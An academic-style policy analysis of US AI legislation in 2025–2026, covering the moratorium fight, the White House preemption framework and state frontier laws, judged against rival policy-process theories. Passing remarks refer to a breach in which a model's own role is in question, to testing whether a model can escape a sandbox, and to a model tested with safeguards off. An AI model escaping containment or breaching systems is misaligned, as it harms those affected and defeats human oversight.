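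Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate passed the amendment 99–1 on July 1, 2025. The margin exaggerates support for state AI laws, because even Cruz voted for the amendment after his compromise collapsed (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Jim Steyer, chief executive of Common Sense Media, said that hours before the vote the moratorium had looked as if it might survive.

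The timing helped frontier-risk advocates. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act weeks earlier, and California would pass SB 53 in September. A moratorium could have forced both states to choose between enforcing those laws and receiving federal money.

Several organisations claim a leading part in defeating the moratorium. Encode says it built the coalition, and Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, says it led a coalition of more than 140 groups. The opposition also included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Republican senators probably cared more about their own governors than about any AI safety group. Frontier-risk advocates helped organise the alliance, but the parents, artists and state officials gave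 it most of its political influence.

The alliance held together that December, when Republican leaders failed to put preemption into the annual defence bill. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* describes a coalition of child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, left-wing politicians and Trump supporters such as Steve Bannon. Its members agreed only in opposing a ban on state laws without strong federal rules to replace them. A federal bill that satisfied some of them could therefore split the coalition.

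### How the White House paired child protection with preemption

Cruz's compromise had tried to split the coalition by exempting child-safety laws, and the White House took up the same approach. Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws hinted at an exemption for child safety, according to Mintz (2026). But the administration's opposition to Utah's bill two months later showed that a child-safety bill could not count on that exemption if it also regulated frontier developers.

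On March 20, 2026, the White House set out what it wanted from Congress in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Child protection comes first. The administration asked Congress to mandate age checks, give parents more control, and require AI services likely to attract minors to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. It cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act as an achievement to build on.

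The White House proposal ends with preemption. Congress would override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", and states could not regulate AI development or penalise developers when someone else uses a model to break the law. These limits would probably eliminate the main duties in California's, New York's and Illinois's frontier laws, although the White House did not name any of them.

The framework offers little in exchange on catastrophic risk. National security agencies would need enough expertise to understand frontier models and plan for their dangers, in consultation with developers. Congress would not create a new federal body to write AI rules. The White House did not propose independent audits, incident reports or a power to stop a dangerous release.

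Even the protection for child-safety laws is uncertain. States could keep "generally applicable" laws, such as bans on child sexual abuse material, when AI is involved, but a law written specifically for chatbots might not qualify. The administration also warned Congress against "ambiguous standards about permissible content" and open-ended liability. Companies could easily raise the same objections to New York's bans on flattery and emotional appeals.

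A parent who mainly wants national chatbot rules could reasonably accept such a bargain, but a frontier-risk advocate would lose almost everything the states have passed. Opponents of state frontier rules can therefore use a window opened by other harms as easily as supporters can, and perhaps more easily, because they only have to offer child-safety groups what those groups already want.

The strategy has not yet worked, because Congress has not enacted the framework. The child-safety parts might move faster than preemption because both parties like them, according to EDUCAUSE's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026). But supporters of preemption have a reason to keep the two together, because they would lose their best bargaining chip if Congress passed the child-safety parts separately. Disagreement over preemption also helped hold up the Senate's frontier talks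 in September.

### Do narrow laws help frontier regulation or replace it?

Critics of borrowing windows opened by other harms argue, with good reason, that a legislator who has voted for a chatbot law can tell voters the problem is being handled. A company can also accept limits on how its product talks to children while keeping its most dangerous research unregulated. Nebraska's legislature enacted the chatbot rules and dropped the frontier ones, and Utah's leaders also put chatbot rules first.

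But neither case shows that the narrow law caused the broader bill to fail. White House opposition better explains the failure in Utah, and Nebraska's frontier bill might have died anyway. In states where leaders wanted frontier rules, laws on other harms did not take their place. Newsom signed SB 53 two weeks before he signed California's first chatbot law, and New York has also passed both kinds of law.

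Supporters can point out that narrow laws make legal tools familiar, such as the independent audits in California's 2026 chatbot law. The Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), a model state bill published in July and endorsed by Garcia, would impose a duty of care and independent safety testing on developers of chatbots that minors can use. If states adopted it, some of the largest AI companies would have to let outsiders test their products, and legislators would have a working example to extend. This would be a form of what Kingdon calls "softening up."

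Liability may be following a similar path. Hawley introduced a product liability bill for AI, the AI LEAD Act, in the same week as his frontier bill in 2025, according to Reason (2025). He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat and an original co-sponsor of the GUARD Act, have since proposed a bill that would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking, according to Crowell & Moring. Their earlier work on chatbots may have made that partnership easier. The bill has not become law.

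However, legal tools designed for one kind of harm do not automatically work for another. An auditor who can tell whether a chatbot flatters children may not know how to test whether a model can escape from a sandbox. And Illinois enacted frontier audits in July 2026, two months before California adopted its chatbot audits, so Illinois cannot have based its audits on California's law.

Democrats will face this choice when they take control of Congress in January. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Associated Press that they might do well to align their proposals with the March framework, but that this could make it hard to convince voters that a bill meets all their concerns (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). Child protection is the easiest issue for Democrats and the White House to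 agree on. Frontier-risk advocates would gain from a child-protection deal only if Democrats refused to give up the state frontier laws for it, or got federal rules at least as strong in return.

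## Do rival theories explain these outcomes better?

Rival theories explain some of these outcomes better. Policy diffusion, the spread of laws from one state to another, explains New York's frontier AI law better than the multiple streams framework does. The advocacy coalition framework is slightly better at explaining why California legislated after the Hugging Face breach and Congress did not. Multiple streams best explains why the same Congress passed a deepfake law but no frontier AI law. Several of these theories often predict the same outcome, which makes it hard to choose between them.

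### Four other explanations

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed punctuated equilibrium theory to explain why most policies barely change for decades and a few then change very fast. Cairney's *Punctuated Equilibrium* (2011) describes a "policy monopoly", a small circle of officials and interest groups who make the decisions and share a "policy image", an accepted way of describing the subject. They keep outsiders away by presenting the problem as solved, dull or too technical. The monopoly breaks when outsiders win attention for a different image and take the subject to a new venue, such as a court, another committee or another level of government. Unlike multiple streams, this theory predicts that action should start where the old insiders have least control and then spread, because attention in one venue quickly draws attention in others.

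In Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith's advocacy coalition framework, legislators, officials, researchers and lobbyists who share basic beliefs about a subject work together for a decade or more. A shock can give one coalition more power or better arguments, but it rarely changes what people believe. DeLeo and colleagues note that "shock" covers recessions and shifts in public opinion as well as disasters. If the framework is right, the same people will still be on the same sides after an event, and each side will cite the event as proof that it was right. In Kingdon's theory, participants are less committed to a side, and entrepreneurs will attach a proposal to whatever problem comes along.

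Interest-group theory holds that a law passes when the industry it would regulate accepts it or is too divided to stop it. On this view, an event matters only if it changes what companies will accept. The theory also predicts that companies can remove the provisions that would cost them most. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology lobbyists did this with SB 53.

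Under policy diffusion, a state can pass a law without having had an incident of its own. It may copy a neighbour because the law seems to work, because a tested text is easier to defend, or because companies want the same rules everywhere. If so, the law's timing and wording should follow another state's law rather than a local event.

| Theory | Why California legislated after the breach and Congress did not | Why Congress passed a deepfake law but no frontier law | Why New York matched California |
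|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple streams | Politics was favourable only in California | Politics was favourable only for the deepfake bill | The governor would not accept the original proposal |
| Punctuated equilibrium | Insiders had less control over the states | Only frontier AI had a monopoly to defend | No clear prediction |
| Advocacy coalitions | Supporters of regulation held power only in California | Only frontier AI divided settled coalitions | The same coalition was active in both states |
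| Interest groups | Companies accepted the state bills but not the federal ones | Companies accepted only the deepfake bill | Companies wanted matching rules |
| Diffusion | States were building on one another's laws | Many more states already had deepfake laws | New York had a text to copy |

### The same breach in Sacramento and Washington

Two months after the breach, Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, California's laws on AI auditors, while the Senate's talks on a frontier bill were heading for a stall. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because there is little evidence that the breach won votes in Sacramento and because the California laws are much less demanding than the federal proposals were. They regulate who may carry out an audit but don't require any company to have one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent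 AI Auditors*.

The more demanding state proposals have not become law either. In late October, New York legislators introduced a "RAISE Act 2.0" that would require assessments by state-licensed examiners and let a state office limit the computing power that developers use, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Its sponsors cited recent AI incidents.

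Punctuated equilibrium describes the spread of activity well. Within months the breach had reached state prosecutors, the Federal Trade Commission and a California court, where the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under the state's computer-access law, Liu reports. But the breach became public too late to explain why advocates and companies turned to the states. Frontier-risk advocates had already done so in 2024 with SB 1047, and companies were doing so by mid-July. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* describes how OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, turned to a state-by-state campaign because the industry's preferred federal legislation was failing.

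The interest-group account explains the outcome in California, where the industry was divided and both auditor bills passed. OpenAI supported the bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

But it was divided in Washington too. On the day Newsom signed the bills, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. OpenAI wanted Congress to pass them before it adjourned in December, and Anthropic also favoured tighter rules, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. President Trump was suspicious of the companies' support. WLRN reports that he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

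A defender of the interest-group account could reply that OpenAI had not really consented. In June the company had asked Congress to override state laws on the same risks, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Its president, Greg Brockman, was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political action committee that campaigned against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's author (Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026)). Brockman also signed the White House accord on self-policing three weeks after OpenAI had called voluntary commitments inadequate. This is a fair reply, but it makes consent very hard to observe, which is a problem for an account that depends on consent.

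The advocacy coalition framework does best here because the breach changed so few people's positions. Bores, Scott Wiener of California and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who wrote the three state frontier laws, jointly called the breach a "warning shot" in September, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Their opponents' views were also well established. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staffer, says some administration officials and their allies had seen state transparency laws as a bigger threat than catastrophic AI risk itself. A draft executive order leaked in late 2025 called the risk a "purely speculative suspicion". Trump expressed a similar view the following September when he used the word "hoax".

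Multiple streams theory also predicts the outcome, since Democrats controlled California and Republicans controlled the federal government. The coalition framework also offers a reason why an alarming event didn't change more minds. But it doesn't account well for OpenAI, which endorsed four California bills that September, including some it had lobbied against. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June also suggest that the administration was less united than the coalition framework implies.

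### One Congress, two subjects

The Congress elected in 2024 passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act within four months of convening but had passed no frontier AI law by early December 2026. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the breach happened with less than six months of the two-year term left.

Industry support does not fully explain these outcomes. It fits the contrast between the deepfake bill, which technology companies endorsed, and the frontier bills, which would put new duties on AI developers. NDTV also describes heavy lobbying and political contributions by technology companies as a major obstacle to regulating them in Congress. But OpenAI supports the DEFIANCE Act too, and the House still has not voted on it.

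If Congress follows the states, as diffusion theory predicts, it should have acted on sexual deepfakes before frontier AI, and it did. Many states had laws on sexual deepfakes before Congress did, whereas only California, New York and Illinois had frontier laws by October 2026, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A problem for this theory is that the state frontier laws made a federal deal harder, because of the dispute over preemption.

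This contrast gives little basis for choosing between punctuated equilibrium and the coalition framework. No group of insiders had a policy on sexual deepfakes to defend, and no lasting coalition wanted to protect the people who made them. In frontier AI, however, developers largely decide for themselves how to test their models and what to tell outsiders, as Branch (2026) points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*. That is close to a policy monopoly over a technical subject. It also divides people who trust companies to manage the risk from people who do not, as the coalition framework would predict.

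Multiple streams theory does better because it can also explain why the deepfake bill failed in one Congress and passed in the next, once the First Lady and House leaders had taken it up.

Later versions of the framework also fit the frontier talks. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes how Nicole Herweg and colleagues separate the "agenda window", which produces a proposal, from a later "decision window", in which party numbers and veto powers matter more. In a 2024 revision, Øvald argues that the agenda window produces only a commitment to act, and that politicians then bargain over what to do. This is close to what happened in September 2026, when senators from both parties wanted a bill but could not agree on a text.

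None of the theories would have predicted the DEFIANCE Act's failure, since the bill had almost no declared opponents. Supporters of multiple streams theory can answer that House leaders were unwilling to hold a vote, but few people could have known that in advance.

### New York's borrowed law

In July 2025 the California and New York bills still took different approaches (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). After California enacted SB 53 that September, Governor Hochul and New York's legislative leaders used it as their framework, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026). New York's amendment reached the legislature on January 6, 2026, and passed its second chamber on March 11. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, call this a remarkably rapid "Sacramento Effect".

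Diffusion clearly explains New York's RAISE Act best. No incident in the state accounts for the timing, and the act's wording changed to match California's. Hochul's stated aim was "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*.

The interest-group account makes much the same prediction, because companies that operate in both states prefer one set of rules. The details of New York's law help to distinguish the two accounts. Its original text defined a critical harm as one that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion in damage. The amended law uses California's figure of more than 50 people, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The lower threshold is stricter, and companies had no obvious reason to want it. New York also kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents.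 But it dropped its ban on releasing dangerous models and did not adopt California's whistleblower protections, as the interest-group account would predict. The companies probably influenced how much New York weakened its bill, while California's law determined most of the replacement text.

Multiple streams explains why the original bill was in trouble, since a governor who objects to a proposal is part of the politics stream. It doesn't explain why the new version looked so much like SB 53. The coalition framework doesn't explain the resemblance either. Advocates in the two states worked together, but New York's had wanted a stronger bill than the one they got.

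However, having a text to copy is not enough to get a law passed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and neither state had passed one by AEI's October count. Divided government could explain the outcome in Michigan, but Democrats control the legislature and the governorship in Massachusetts, as they did in all three states that had frontier laws.

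The RAISE Act 2.0 will be harder to interpret if it passes. Its sponsors cite incidents such as the breach, so multiple streams would explain it as a response to a problem. But Illinois had already required outside audits, so New York may just be copying again. Comparing the bill's audit provisions with those of Illinois would help show which explanation is better.

### Does the politics stream already contain the rivals?

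Supporters of multiple streams can reasonably reply that two of these theories are not really rivals. Kingdon included interest groups and party control in the politics stream from the start, so evidence that either one decided a bill's fate also supports the framework. This defence works less well for diffusion, which concerns what happens in other states, although a law passed elsewhere can add a proposal to the policy stream.

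This defence makes the framework less predictive. If hostile companies, a hostile president and an uncooperative Speaker all count as unfavourable politics, then "the streams did not join" describes any bill that fails. Scholars have made the problem worse by adding streams. Signé lists proposals for a technology stream, a social stream, and separate "process" and "programme" streams. Each addition makes the framework fit more cases, so fewer outcomes could show it to be wrong. Signé reports that critics question whether it is a testable theory or only a way of describing what happened.

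One answer is to score a bill before anyone knows the result, using propositions by Cairney and Zahariadis that Signé summarizes. They hold that a proposal is more likely to succeed if voters associate the subject with the governing party, if it fits the national mood as politicians see it, and if it faces little organised opposition. The DEFIANCE Act would have scored well on at least the last two in January 2026, so its failure counts as a wrong prediction. One wrong prediction does not refute a claim about likelihood, but it does show that the framework can be tested.

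The rival theories are also flexible. Cairney notes that an event can set off an "explosive process" that lasts for years, so five months without a federal law is weak evidence against punctuated equilibrium. The coalition framework covers a decade or more, and it defines a shock so broadly that a researcher can usually find one shortly before any law. Explaining the law by that shock is circular, and the same circularity makes it unsafe to identify focusing events by working backwards from statutes.

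The Congress that meets in January 2027 will be a better test, because the theories make different predictions about it. The coalition framework predicts that frontier bills will advance even without a new incident, since supporters of regulation will control the committees. If interest groups matter most, progress will depend on whether companies get the preemption they want. Multiple streams puts more weight on Trump's veto. Diffusion predicts that the next laws will come from other states, with wording close to California's or Illinois's.

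### Passing a law is not the same as learning

All five theories try to explain why a law passes, but a law can pass without anyone understanding what went wrong. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, stress that legislation after an event is not evidence of learning. They distinguish instrumental learning, about whether a policy's tools work, from social learning, about what caused the problem and how to define it. Congress showed instrumental learning in 2020 when it changed the rules for pandemic loans after small businesses told it they were too rigid.

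By this standard, California's auditor laws show little learning from the breach. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state could not expect industry to "grade its own homework" (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). But the audits the laws cover mainly check whether a company has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law, so an auditor might never ask why a company tested a dangerous model with its safeguards off.

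Newsom's executive order of September 18 looks more like an attempt to learn. In it, he brought forward some of the auditor laws' deadlines by about a year, asked a group of experts how to strengthen the state's existing AI safety laws, and raised the possibility of placing independent assessors inside frontier AI companies.

At least one provision of the RAISE Act 2.0 responds to something people learned from the breach. Ben Snyder of Encode told StateScoop that the outside researchers who investigated it had limited access to OpenAI's information and only a few days to work. The bill's licensed examiners are meant to fix those problems. The bill's limits on computing power address a different fear, that companies will use AI to accelerate AI research faster than safety measures can keep up.

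Social learning is harder to find, because people still disagree about the cause. A legislature could require a kill switch, or hold careless companies liable, without working out whether the machine or OpenAI's decisions were more to blame.

People can also learn without passing a law, as the federal agencies did when they wrote their October advice on testing AI agents.

Copying can even spread a mistake. When New York adopted California's text, it copied its narrow definition of a reportable incident, which might not have covered the breach four months later.
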